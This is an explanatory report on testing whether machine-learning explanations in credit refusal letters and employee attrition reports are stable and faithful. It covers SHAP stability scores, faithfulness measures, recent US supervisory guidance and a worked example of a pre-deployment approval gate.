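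Across all the datasets, 86 percent of the errors in direction presented a favourable feature as a reason for the bad outcome. These errors are hard to spot because they sound sensible. In German Credit, for example, having no checking account counts in an applicant's favour, but gpt-4o-mini never described this correctly. Among the Saudi employees, having one to five years of experience always lowered the predicted risk of leaving, but gpt-4o-mini reversed the direction in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had that much experience, and gpt-4o-mini stated the direction of the most important feature correctly for 37 percent of women and 70 percent of men. It also wrote that some employees with outside job offers had received few, and a manager who believed this would misjudge how easily those employees could leave.

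Repeating the request would not have exposed these errors, because both studies set their language models to give the most likely wording each time, which keeps the text nearly the same from run to run. A narrative that reverses the attributions it describes can therefore do so on every run.

Comparing the narrative with the attributions is more useful. Pratama and Tseng recommend checking that every feature it names was among those supplied, that each direction is correct and that the largest factor appears. If a narrative fails, the lender would send a standard text instead. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a checker that extracts each feature's rank, direction and value from the narrative and lists any mismatches with the SHAP results. Such checkers usually rely on a language model too. The one used in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* made no errors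 on 94 of 100 sampled narratives, so some faulty ones could still pass and some correct ones would fail.

US lenders can avoid the problem altogether by writing one fixed phrase for each factor and having ordinary software insert the right ones, since Regulation B accepts reasons of only a few words. A manager may find a full paragraph about an employee more useful, but she should also see the attributions behind it.

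## Is a stable explanation a correct one?

Suppose a lender computes exact SHAP values, keeps its comparison group fixed, averages several models and inserts a standard phrase for each factor. Its letters will then give much the same reasons after most small corrections and routine updates. Those reasons could still be wrong, and a high stability score might make people less likely to question them.

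### A tool that always names income

A tool that ignored the model and gave income as the reason for every refusal would have a CIES of 1 for every applicant, because no change to the record would alter its attributions. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) raised this problem in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, where they proposed their own stability measure. They point out that a "vacuous constant explanation" does best on such a measure, so they also measure faithfulness.

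Their measure of faithfulness is called *infidelity*. The analyst changes the record, uses the attributions to predict how much the score will change, and compares the prediction with what the model does:

$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(I^{\top}\phi - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\right)^2\right]$$

Here *x* is the record, *I* the change to it, *φ* the list of attributions and *f* the model. The formula averages the squared error over all the changes the analyst tries, so 0 is a perfect result. In this invented case, the analyst resets one feature at a time to a typical value, and each reset counts as a change of one unit:

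| | Card utilization | Late payments | Income | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual fall in risk after the reset | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.02 | |
| Attributions from a faithful tool | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Attributions from the income tool | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.0168 |

The language model gpt-4o-mini was consistent but wrong when it reversed the effect of one to five years' experience for nearly every Saudi employee it described. A tool that gave everyone roughly the prediction model's average ranking would also look steadier than one that responded to individual cases. Earlier research reviewed by Văduva and colleagues shows that explanation tools can also be designed to mislead, which a stability test alone would not reveal.

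*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) takes a more favourable view of stability. It argues that robust explanations should help researchers find faithful ones, because without robustness several explanations of the same behaviour can coexist and point to different conclusions. The income tool shows that robustness is not enough, so passing a repeat test is only weak evidence for a tool. Failing one is strong evidence against it, because two conflicting answers to the same question cannot both be accurate. For example, if a tool runs twice on the same record and model, and attributes 0.12 to card utilization the first time and 0.02 the second, at least one answer is wrong, provided both runs were meant to answer the same question.

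### Three tests of faithfulness with three different winners

Adding a faithfulness test raises the problem of which one to use. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega compared infidelity with two measures that test only a short list of features, like the list a reader sees in a refusal letter. *Sufficiency* is how far the score falls when the analyst keeps the listed features and removes the rest. A small fall is good because it shows that the listed features nearly produce the score by themselves. *Comprehensiveness* is how far the score falls when the analyst removes only the listed features, so a large fall is good.

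They constructed a model with four features that gives a certain case a score of 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They then applied the three measures to three possible explanations of that score:

| Explanation | Attributions | Two features listed | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
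| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation scores best on each measure, and any two measures rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders. Explanation A exactly matches the effect of removing each feature separately. But features 1 and 2 alone produce a score of only 1, so a short list of those two does badly on sufficiency. Explanation C scores best on comprehensiveness for the same reason, since removing features 3 and 4 leaves only features 1 and 2.

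The conflict arises because the features interact, and lenders use tree ensembles to capture such interactions. The model is not otherwise unusual, since adding a feature never lowers its score. One constructed example shows that such reversals can happen, but not how often they would happen with real borrowers.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement, because a list of reasons can be read as different claims. "Late payments and low income" could mean that the applicant's score would have been much better without these two problems, which comprehensiveness tests, or that the two problems were enough to produce the score, which sufficiency tests. They rewrite eight published measures as combinations of three choices: which altered records to compare with the original, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results. In their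 view, whoever picks a measure has to justify those choices by the explanation's purpose.

### What the purpose of a refusal letter settles

They test this on adverse action notices, using the Shapley method for groups of related features that Nair and colleagues developed at Wells Fargo.

Shanklin and colleagues give good reasons for choosing a reference case close to the approval standard. A notice explains why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving her, and one of the CFPB's two example methods uses such a reference case. Congress also wanted notices to educate applicants, and comparing an applicant with someone who barely passed teaches her more about where she fell short than comparing her with an ideal borrower. This is a convincing case for what a lender should do, but the law doesn't require it, since the CFPB's other example compares the applicant with all applicants.

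Knowing the purpose of the notice is not enough to decide how to handle joint effects. In their example, a short credit history and high card utilization together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything without the other. Late payments add 3 and credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the record.

| Factor | Share under the Shapley method | Improvement if only this factor is corrected |
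|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Card utilization | 2 | 4 |

A letter with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries, although correcting either of the other two factors would help the applicant more. If the utilization figure were a mistake, the letter would give her no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the last column can also mislead. If the model applies a penalty when either of two factors is bad, and she has both, correcting only one would not remove the penalty, so the ranking would attribute none of it to either factor. Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open.

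A lender could avoid the dilemma in this example by giving four reasons, which is within the number the CFPB considers helpful. When it has to choose between the two columns, a stability test won't help, because both could stay the same after every small error. The lender first has to decide what its letters claim, and can then test whether that claim is true.

### Does CIES only measure how smooth the model is?

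Explanations may be stable simply because the model's scores hardly change. With SHAP, this link is partly arithmetic, because the attributions add up to the difference between the score and a base value. If the score rises by 0.05, the attributions must change by at least 0.05 in total. If stability scores measured only how much the model's scores change, a lender could check that directly and skip the explanations.

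Văduva and colleagues tested this objection on their own index. For each person, they calculated *prediction stability*, which is 1 minus the average change in the predicted probability across the 20 altered copies of the record. They then measured how closely people's CIES ranks followed their prediction stability ranks. The shared variance is roughly the square of the correlation:

| Model | Rank correlation | Shared variance |
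|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.72 | 52% |
| XGBoost | 0.44 | 20% |
| CatBoost | 0.38 | 15% |
| LightGBM | 0.33 | 11% |

About half of the variation in CIES is related to how stable the predictions are for the random forest, compared with only 11 to 20 percent for the boosted models. Văduva and colleagues conclude that CIES captures something specific to explanations. They also found many cases in which the explanation changed but the prediction barely did, as happened to the invented loan applicant. Checking only the predictions would miss these cases.

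The objection therefore fails as a general claim, but the 80 to 89 percent probably overstates the case against it. Some of the leftover variation must be chance, since each score comes from only 20 random copies. Some comes from dividing by the size of the explanation, which lowers CIES for people whose attributions are small. Units may matter too, because the study may have measured boosted models' attributions in log-odds but their predictions as probabilities. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.62, but raises one of 0.018 only to 0.029. If the units did differ, a boosted model's attributions could shift a lot while its predicted probability hardly changed, which would weaken the correlation for boosted models but not for the forest.

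Văduva and colleagues also reply that the cause doesn't matter to a manager, who will distrust inconsistent reasons wherever they come from. That is a fair point about managers, but whoever has to fix the problem needs to know whether to change the model or the explanation tool. The cause also matters when an employer compares models. The random forest's CIES is high partly because its predictions are smooth, and on the original attrition data, where its CIES was 0.936, it missed most of the employees who left. An employer that chose a model by CIES alone could end up with consistent explanations from a model that rarely identifies the employees who will leave.

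An analyst can separate the two effects fairly easily by also reporting how much the reasons shift in copies whose score barely changed, since a large change in score can't have caused those shifts.

### When the reasons ought to change

The invented applicant's first reason changed when a clerk corrected her income from $3,000 to $3,060. The explanation tool could have been right both times. The model might put more weight on high utilization when income is below $3,050 and more on a short history when it is above. Attributions of 0.09 for utilization and 0.05 for history would then be accurate for the first record, and the same values swapped would be accurate for the second. Averaging the two explanations would give a more stable answer, 0.07 for each feature, but it would not accurately describe how the model scored either record.

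Smoothing an explanation means averaging it over similar cases, and researchers disagree about whether this helps. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) cites evidence that smoothing makes some attributions less faithful. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) argues that every method must trade faithfulness against robustness and that the right balance depends on the task. But Yeh and colleagues found that moderate smoothing improved both in most of their experiments.

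These results can all be true because faithfulness depends on the size of the change the explanation is supposed to predict. Suppose a model's estimate of risk falls steadily by 0.03 as income rises from $2,990 to $3,010 and is flat everywhere else. For an applicant who earns $3,000, the estimate falls by 0.0015 per dollar. That slope is correct for a $5 raise, but for a $500 raise it predicts a fall of 0.75, when the actual fall would be 0.015. Averaging the slope over incomes from $2,500 to $3,500 gives a fall of 0.00003 per dollar, which is exactly right for the $500 raise but far too small for the $5 raise.

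A US refusal letter has to describe how the lender scored the record it actually had, so smoothing is a poor way to make the reasons stable. A stability check can instead identify applicants whose reasons change easily, so that the lender can find out why. The lender can take the records with incomes of $3,000 and $3,060, reset utilization to a typical value in both, and run the model. If the predicted risk falls much further for one than for the other, the model does treat them differently, and the explanation tool is probably not at fault.

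The lender must then decide whether the model should behave that way. If $3,050 is the income limit for a subsidy that helps people repay, the reasons should change there. If the threshold is an accident of the training data, the lender should change the model, for example by grouping incomes into wider intervals. Yeh and colleagues also consider retraining the model to improve its explanations, but acknowledge that this isn't always possible. A lender that rents its model may only be able to report the problem to the vendor.

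### Why a stable "overtime" may not be a cause

An explanation can be both stable and faithful and still mislead a manager, because it describes the model rather than the employee she has to deal with. In *Explainable deep learning for healthcare workforce attrition*, Yin, Lu and Mei (2026) trained a neural network on records of healthcare workers. The features that SHAP consistently ranked as most important were overtime, satisfaction with the work environment, marital status, job involvement, time in the current role, age and commuting distance. Yin and colleagues derived three "retention levers" from these features: less overtime, a better working environment and help with commuting. A hospital can't change its nurses' ages or marriages, so a feature with a high SHAP value isn't necessarily a lever. Yin and colleagues call the levers hypotheses that would need testing on real staff.

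Finding the same top feature in a second dataset may add less than it seems to. The healthcare records are an altered version of the fictional IBM data, so an analyst who found overtime near the top in both datasets would have been looking at the same invented people. Yin and colleagues had presented the IBM data as an independent check, but they withdrew that claim in *Correction* (2026) after comparing the records. They found that the 1,676 healthcare workers corresponded to 1,470 distinct IBM profiles, 206 of which appeared twice.

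Even real data can give overtime a high and stable attribution when it has no effect on who leaves. Take an invented company with 1,000 employees, half of them in understaffed teams:

| Team | Work overtime | Of these, left | No overtime | Of these, left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understaffed | 400 | 120 (30%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Fully staffed | 100 | 10 (10%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| All employees | 500 | 130 (26%) | 500 | 70 (14%) |

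The personnel file records overtime but not staffing. A model trained on it will correctly estimate a 26 percent risk of leaving for people who work overtime and 14 percent for the rest. The average is 20 percent, so the attribution for overtime is +0.06. This attribution describes the model accurately and would barely change if the company retrained the model on similar records. But within each type of team, people who work overtime are no more likely to leave than people who don't. If the two groups don't differ in any other way, capping overtime would not prevent anyone from leaving.

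The company could test whether a cap works by capping the hours of a random 200 out of 400 people who work overtime and waiting a year. If 32 people with the cap leave (16 percent) and 52 without it do (26 percent), the cap probably works, because the gap of 10 percentage points is about two and a half times its standard error. If 50 people with the cap leave instead of 32, the estimated benefit is one percentage point, though a trial of this size couldn't rule out a benefit of nine. Randomizing whole teams would be safer, because capping one person's hours may push work onto colleagues, but it would take more employees.

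A company that can't run an experiment can compare employees within the same type of team, as the table does. This works only if the company has recorded staffing and anything else that affects both overtime and leaving. If any of this data is missing, retraining the attrition model a hundred times would not supply it.

A lender has an easier task when an applicant asks what would change its decision. To find out whether paying down her card would get her accepted, the lender can lower the balance in her record, recalculate everything that depends on it and run the model again. Whether a lower balance would make her more likely to repay is a causal question, like the one about overtime, but the lender doesn't have to answer it in a refusal letter.

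### Would a simpler model make the explanation tool unnecessary?

A lender that uses a scorecard can read the reasons for a decision directly from the points. It doesn't have to choose between SHAP and LIME, and the reasons can't vary with a tool's random sampling. Whether a scorecard is worth using depends on how much accuracy the lender gives up, and recent results on credit data differ widely.

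In *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025) trained models on Lending Club loans issued up to July 2015 and tested them on loans from roughly the next three years. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. Logistic regression scored 0.665 and XGBoost 0.669. An *explainable boosting machine*, which learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results, scored highest at 0.674. The lender can plot each curve and see how much that feature contributes to an applicant's score. The model can also include interactions between pairs of features, but these improved the F1 score by at most 0.4 percent in a reduced version with few features. Schwartz and colleagues did not tune their models extensively, so a specialist might get better results from XGBoost.

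Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, found a much larger performance gap between logistic regression and more complex models on the Taiwanese credit card data. Their hybrid model, which adds a boosted model to correct a logistic scorecard's errors, reached an AUC of 0.776, compared with about 0.719 for logistic regression and 0.775 for XGBoost. A lender with similar customers would lose a lot of predictive performance by using the scorecard alone. Kanziga et al. did not test an explainable boosting machine, which might have closed some of the gap.

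The hybrid doesn't remove the need for an explanation tool either. Kanziga and colleagues call a prediction fully interpretable if the scorecard's estimate makes up at least 90 percent of the combined size of the estimate and the correction. Only 6.3 percent of the Taiwanese test cases qualified, and the definition favours people with a high estimated risk. When the scorecard's share is below 70 percent, they use SHAP to explain the correction. In survey data from four East African countries, where the model predicted who had a bank account, predictions for rural people were 18 percentage points more likely to fall below 70 percent than those for urban people. A lender using such a hybrid could give the people with the thinnest records the reasons that are hardest to check.

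Complex models have shown little advantage in predicting attrition, but the data are poor. In Yin and colleagues' corrected results, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.933, compared with 0.943 for gradient boosting, 0.927 for a random forest and 0.916 for the neural network. Logistic regression identified 85 percent of the leavers and gradient boosting 63 percent, but 45 percent of the people logistic regression flagged had stayed. These results come from the altered IBM records, so they show little about a real workforce.

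*Integrating SAINT with Tree-Based Models* (Derrazi and Pourmostafa Roshan Sharami, 2026) used a larger attrition dataset of 74,498 records. Boosted trees scored about 0.853, a transformer (a type of neural network) scored 0.843, and combining the two did not help. The study didn't include logistic regression, so its results are evidence against using anything more complex than boosted trees, but they don't show whether an employer needs boosted trees or could use logistic regression instead.

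Evidence from real workplaces is even scarcer. *WELD* (2025) tried to predict who would leave from the facial expressions of 27 employees, 14 of whom left. Gradient boosting had a higher AUC than logistic regression (0.786 versus 0.747) but classified fewer people correctly (18 versus 20). Predictions of how long people would stay were close to chance. A difference of two people is too small a basis for choosing between model types, so an employer would have to compare them on its own records.

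Explanations can also differ between simple models. In Schwartz and colleagues' comparison, logistic regression ranked the borrower's credit score first, while the explainable boosting machine ranked the loan amount first. Part of this difference may come from measuring importance differently for each model.

Refitting the same scorecard can change the reasons too. Suppose a lender refits its scorecard after a year, and a refused applicant whose record hasn't changed falls short of the reference case by these invented numbers of points:

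| Factor | Shortfall on the old scorecard | Shortfall on the new scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| Number of late payments | 14 | 9 |
| Amount past due | 8 | 13 |
| Short credit history | 11 | 11 |
| Total | 33 | 33 |

The first reason has changed from the number of late payments to the amount past due, although her total is the same. People with many late payments usually owe more past-due money, so points can shift from one factor to the other with little effect on the regression's accuracy. The same happens in tree ensembles when features overlap, but with scorecards the lender can find every affected applicant by comparing two tables of points. The lender could also combine the two factors into one reason, "late payments", which would account for 22 points and come first on both scorecards.

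## How can stability checks be built into approval before deployment?

Even a scorecard's reasons can change after a refit, so choosing a simpler model doesn't remove the need to check them. The best time to check is before the model's first decision, when no applicant or manager has acted on an unreliable explanation. Large US banks already test their credit models at that stage. A stability check would fit into that review, although supervisors don't ask for one in their guidance on credit models.

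### What US bank supervisors expect

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency replaced their 2011 guidance on the risks of using models. Under the Federal Reserve's new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, banks generally validate a model before first using it. A bank with an urgent need may start earlier, but should then tell the people who rely on the model about its limitations and consider restricting its use. Validation includes "effective challenge", which is criticism from experts who are independent of the developers and have enough influence to get changes made. The bank then monitors the model in use, and adjusts or rebuilds it if it stops performing as expected. The same principles apply to a vendor's model, even if the vendor keeps the code and data secret.

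The guidance barely covers explanations. It mentions "interpretability measures" once, as possibly more practical than evaluating a model's theory, and never discusses the reasons a bank gives to applicants. An explanation tool such as SHAP arguably counts as a model itself, because the agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. But they define model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences, and a misleading refusal letter may cost the applicant money without costing the bank any.

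The older definition, quoted in FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models* (2026), was broader and covered adverse consequences in general. FinRegLab, a research organization, drew up the framework with a group of banks shortly before the guidance changed. FinRegLab also found that a few banks put the choice of explanation tool through their model review, while others don't.

Supervisors will not criticize banks for ignoring the new guidance, but banks can still face action for breaking the law, including the law on refusal notices. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), which announced the change, also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. The law firm Goodwin (2026) reports that in May the OCC listed lack of explainability and unsettled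 validation methods among the challenges of more advanced AI.

The April guidance excludes generative AI, so it doesn't cover a language model that turns attributions into a letter, even though such a model can reverse the direction of a reason. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework published on 4 November for the examiners who inspect national banks, comes closer to covering such a model. "Super intelligence" is the OCC's new term for AI in general, but the OCC (2026) notes in a footnote that the framework applies more to generative systems and to agents, which act on their own, than to ordinary models. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists explainability among the factors a bank may consider when it rates a system's risk. However, Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review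 of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC set no new expectations and does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. Banks therefore have no firm supervisory standard for testing language models that write these letters.

In late November, Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected that the framework ignores the risk of AI rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). The group has also called for independent audits of lending models. In August, it had asked for generative AI and agents to come under the April guidance (Better Markets, 2026).

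The first objection is partly misdirected, because most credit models are not generative and Regulation B already requires lenders to give specific reasons, regardless of what the OCC tells its examiners. But the April guidance gives no method for testing those reasons, and both banks and independent auditors would need one.

### FinRegLab's substitution test

FinRegLab advises lenders to validate an explanation tool on the model and task they will use it for, because even widely used tools have many options that don't suit every case. Its suggested test starts with applicants whom the model would refuse. For each reason in an applicant's draft refusal letter, the analyst replaces the values behind that reason with those of a randomly chosen strong applicant and runs the model again. The predicted risk should fall, and the reason should move down the list of reasons. Repeating this with several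 strong applicants gives an average effect and a margin of error.

In FinRegLab's example, the applicant's four largest attributions all concern late card payments: 0.20, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.15. A letter with four reasons would mention nothing else. When the lender groups them, late payments come to 0.70, high credit utilization to 0.20, and unsecured balances and a recent bankruptcy to 0.10 each. The analyst then substitutes the payment record of someone who has never paid late. Late payments disappear from the list, utilization comes first with 0.23, and the predicted risk falls, all of which supports the original reason. (FinRegLab adds up the attributions within each group. Sudjianto and Burakov's warning that a group's own share can differ from that sum applies here.)

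Even a tool that gave income as a reason for everyone would often pass this half of the test, because substituting a strong applicant's income would lower most people's predicted risk at least slightly. FinRegLab therefore suggests also substituting values for reasons the letter left out. If one of those lowers the risk more than the stated reasons do, either the list is flawed or the lender hasn't decided whether its letters report each factor's share of the gap in risk or the benefit of correcting that factor alone.

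The test measures faithfulness, so it could give a good result for a record with an income of $3,000 without showing that the letter would change at $3,060. The lender also needs a stability check.

### What employers can use

The bank guidance could cover a bank's attrition model for its own staff, but the bank could reasonably classify that model as immaterial and do little more than keep track of it. The guidance doesn't apply to other employers, but they can draw on some of the laws described earlier, such as Colorado's requirement that developers disclose known limitations and material updates, and the EU AI Act's future requirement that high-risk systems perform consistently. These laws give an employer grounds to ask its software vendor for evidence, but they don't specify a test of the reasons a model gives. Employers can also adopt the banks' practice of having someone other than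 the developers test a model before its first use.

### Claim, argument and evidence

Safety engineers often organize this kind of review as an *assurance case*, which consists of a claim about a system, the evidence for it, and an argument that the evidence is sufficient.

A lender could claim that an ordinary data error would change a major reason in the letter for fewer than 1 percent of refused applicants. This can be tested once its terms are defined, while "the explanations are credible" is too vague to test. An ordinary error is one like those in the lender's own log of corrections. A major reason accounts for at least a fifth of the gap between the applicant and the reference group. It changes if it drops off the letter or reverses direction, so swaps in order and small reasons that come and go at the bottom of the list don't count. If an altered record would have led to approval,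 there is no second letter to compare, so the lender counts that case separately.

The argument has to cover each way in which the reasons could go wrong, and the lender should test these one at a time so that it can tell what caused a failure:

| What the lender needs to show | What the analyst changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The tool gives consistent answers | Nothing; the tool runs twice | Record, model and settings |
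| Ordinary errors rarely change a major reason | The record | Model and settings |
| Routine retraining rarely changes a major reason | The training records and random seed | Record and settings |
| The reasons don't depend on an arbitrary choice | The background sample or reference group, within reasonable limits | Record and model |
| The reasons describe the model | The values behind each reason, as in FinRegLab's test | Model and settings |

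The repeat run comes first, because a tool that gives different explanations for the same input will make every other result look worse. The evidence for approval consists of the results, including the worst cases and those for groups such as people with short credit histories. The worst cases matter because, as Văduva and colleagues point out about CIES, a model that averages 0.95 but scores 0.20 for some customers can still be a serious problem for them.

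The lender should set the pass marks, and decide what it will do if the model fails, before anyone sees the results. Once the launch is near, everyone involved has a reason to find a disappointing number acceptable. A reviewer who didn't build the model then looks for gaps in the case for approval. For example, a log of corrections leaves out errors that nobody noticed, so the reviewer might ask for a second test based on a manual check of 200 files.

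Finally, the lender records the model and software versions, the random seeds, the reference group, the altered records and every failure. Without these, the next reviewer can't tell whether an update made the reasons better or worse.

### Pass marks and sample size

A lender that used a CIES of 0.8 as its pass mark would let through failures that applicants and managers would notice, because an explanation whose first reason changes in every altered copy can still score 0.96. Văduva and colleagues label scores above 0.8 as high credibility in one of their charts, but they chose that mark themselves and didn't test it against anyone's decisions. They also apply it inconsistently. They call XGBoost's explanations unreliable without further checks at 0.816 with 5 percent noise, yet they call CatBoost's credible at 0.836 with 10 percent noise.

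A failure rate is easier to interpret, but it requires a large sample. Suppose a lender tests 100 refused applicants, as many cases as Văduva and colleagues used for each CIES average, and no major reason changes. A true failure rate of 3 percent would still produce this result about 5 percent of the time, so the lender can't rule out a rate of about 3 percent with the usual 95 percent confidence. If the lender refuses 50,000 applicants a year, an ordinary error would have changed up to 1,500 of their notices.

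A stability check that makes 20 altered copies of each of 100 people's records still has 100 independent cases, not 2,000, because the copies add information only about those people.

Each test in this table would show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent. The last column gives the chance that a good system, with a true rate of 0.5 percent, would pass:

| Refused applicants tested | Failures allowed | Chance that the good system passes |
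|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 44% |
| 3,000 | 20 | 92% |

A small sample is a poor choice even for a lender that trusts its model, because the model would probably fail the test through bad luck. The sample must also include enough applicants from each group the lender cares about. If only 100 of the 3,000 applicants have short credit histories, the test can't show that their failure rate is below 3 percent, even if none of them fails.

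The 1 percent limit is a judgement, because none of the experiments described so far shows how much harm a given failure rate does to applicants. A lender could start from the share of letters it has to correct under its current system and require the new model to do better.

### A gate for a lender

A hypothetical lender refuses 50,000 applicants a year and wants to replace its scorecard with a tree ensemble. It computes exact SHAP values against a fixed group of applicants who narrowly passed, and its refusal letters give up to four reasons. An analyst from outside the development team draws a random sample of 3,000 refused applicants and makes one altered copy of each record, using errors from the correction log. For the retraining test, she compares each applicant's letter with the one they would get from a model trained on different random samples of borrowers. The numbers below are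 invented. The fourth column shows the highest failure rate consistent with the result at 95 percent confidence.

| Test | Limit | Failures | Highest plausible rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same record explained twice | No failures | 0 of 3,000 | 0.1% | Pass |
| Ordinary errors, all applicants | 1% | 12 of 3,000 | 0.65% | Pass |
| Ordinary errors, credit history under two years | 2% | 9 of 400 | 3.9% | Fail |
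| Retraining | 5% | 246 of 3,000 | 9.1% | Fail |
| Substitution of better values | 1% | 6 of 3,000 | 0.4% | Pass |

Nine of the 12 failures for ordinary errors come from the 400 people with short histories. The lender would have missed this pattern if it had reported only the average, which looks good.

The lender decided in advance how to respond to each failure. It looks at the letters that changed after retraining and finds that in most of them, the amount past due replaced the number of late payments. It combines the two into one reason and repeats all the tests on 3,000 new applicants, because a change to the letter could affect every result. This time, retraining changes a major reason for 96 of them, and the highest plausible rate of such changes is 3.8 percent.

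Explanations for applicants with short histories still fail the stability check, so the lender approves the model on condition that these applicants' letters get an extra check. The group receives about 6,700 refusals a year, and a loan officer spending 15 minutes on each would need almost 1,700 hours. It would take less staff time to make 20 altered copies of each of these records at the time of the decision, and send the case to an officer only if a major reason changes in at least one copy. At the failure rate in the first test, officers would review between 150 and 3,000 cases a year, depending on whether the failures are concentrated in a few records or spread across many.

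The officer's job is to check the entry that the reasons depend on. For the hypothetical applicant with the misstated income, an officer would have asked for a payslip before the lender wrote to her. She would have received one letter, based on the correct income, and probably kept her savings. Regulation B allows 30 days, which is usually enough time to ask for a document.

### A gate for an employer

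An employer has fewer people to test than a lender does. Unlike a lender, it doesn't owe employees an exact account of what the model scored, so it can leave a reason out of an explanation.

Suppose the technician's employer has 1,000 employees, and its attrition model flags 120 of them. The employer can test the explanations for all 120 instead of a sample. With so few records, the main risk is that explanations will change when the model is retrained, so the analyst trains 100 models on different random samples of the personnel file, which takes little time on a dataset this small. She also alters the 120 records to match past payroll mistakes, such as a start date off by a month or a missing week of overtime.

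The test checks the claim that routine retraining or an ordinary payroll error would seldom change the first reason in a manager's report. Before the test, the employer decides to show a first reason only if at least 95 of the 100 models put it first, with the same direction, on both the original and the altered record. Even if 95 models agree, the true share of models that would disagree could still be about 10 percent. The employer also decides that managers will see no individual reasons if fewer than half of the flagged employees have a first reason that meets this standard.

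In this invented case, 66 of the 120 employees pass the stability test. For the other 54, the report gives the risk, notes that the test found no reliable first reason, and suggests that the manager talk to the employee. Those conversations take 27 hours in total, at half an hour each. The technician would almost certainly be among the 54, because two of the five models trained on January's records ranked pay above overtime. His manager would have had to ask him what was wrong, and he could have told her about the overtime before she gave him a raise of $5,000 a year.

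The 66 stable reasons need careful wording. The employer has tested the claim that "overtime contributed most to this score", but this test can't support a causal claim such as "he may leave because of overtime".

An employer that rents its software usually can't retrain the model, but it can submit altered records and compare the results, because this requires only the model's inputs and outputs. It has to get the retraining results from the vendor. It should ask for them before signing the contract, when it can also insist on a test account, advance notice of updates, and access to the previous version for comparison.

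### What to do when a model fails

The right response depends on which test the model failed:

| Response | When it helps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Group overlapping features | The features call for the same action | Less specific reasons |
| Average several models | Reasons change with the random seed or training sample | More computing and a more complex system to maintain |
| Change the model | Reasons reverse direction or depend on accidental thresholds | Development time and possibly accuracy |
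| Withhold the reason and send the case to a person | The fragile cases are few and easy to identify | Staff time and delay |
| Do not deploy | Failures are common, or nobody can find the cause | The loss of whatever the new model does better |

Grouping features takes the least work of the options, but it is also the easiest to misuse. FinRegLab advises against combining two features only because they are correlated, and warns that careless grouping can hide how a model works. It reports that some lenders avoid even the debt-to-income ratio, partly because the debt and income figures may come from different sources. An applicant who suspects an error needs to know whether to contact the credit bureau about her debts or her bank about her income.

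A lender that averages several models must also use the average to make its decisions. An employer can instead keep one model for the scores and use the others to decide whether a reason is reliable enough to show.

When a feature's effect changes direction, the lender can often fix the model by adding a *monotonic constraint*, which forces the predicted risk to move only one way as the feature rises. For example, a constraint on income could ensure that a higher income never raises anyone's predicted risk. FinRegLab points out that the constraint can also remove a real pattern. Models often learn that people who use very little of their credit are riskier than those who use a moderate amount, and that people who use most of it are riskier still. Constraining credit utilization would simplify the reasons but make the predictions worse. The lender could instead keep this pattern and write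 separate reasons for "too little" and "too much" utilization.

A US lender can't withhold a principal reason, so it can hold back only the automatic letter while a person checks the case. If it has to do this for a large share of applicants, the model isn't ready to deploy.

Before rejecting a new model, a lender should run the same stability check on the scorecard or loan officer the model would replace. The lender may never have tested the reasons the current system gives, and keeping that system doesn't protect anyone if it is worse.

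### Monitoring after approval

Approval applies to one version of a system, so the lender should repeat the check when it retrains the model, changes a data supplier, updates the explanation software, edits the letter template or chooses a new reference group. A change in lending policy can also affect explanations, even if the model stays the same. For example, if the lender compares refused applicants with people who narrowly passed, raising the cut-off changes the comparison group. FinRegLab notes that some lenders compare applicants with the highest possible score instead, partly because that benchmark stays the same when the cut-off changes.

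Some lenders also track how often each reason appears. According to FinRegLab, a large shift can mean that the lender's applicants have changed or that the model is performing differently. But the totals can stay the same even when individual explanations are unstable. For example, an update might change 500 people's first reason from utilization to length of history and another 500 people's from length of history to utilization.

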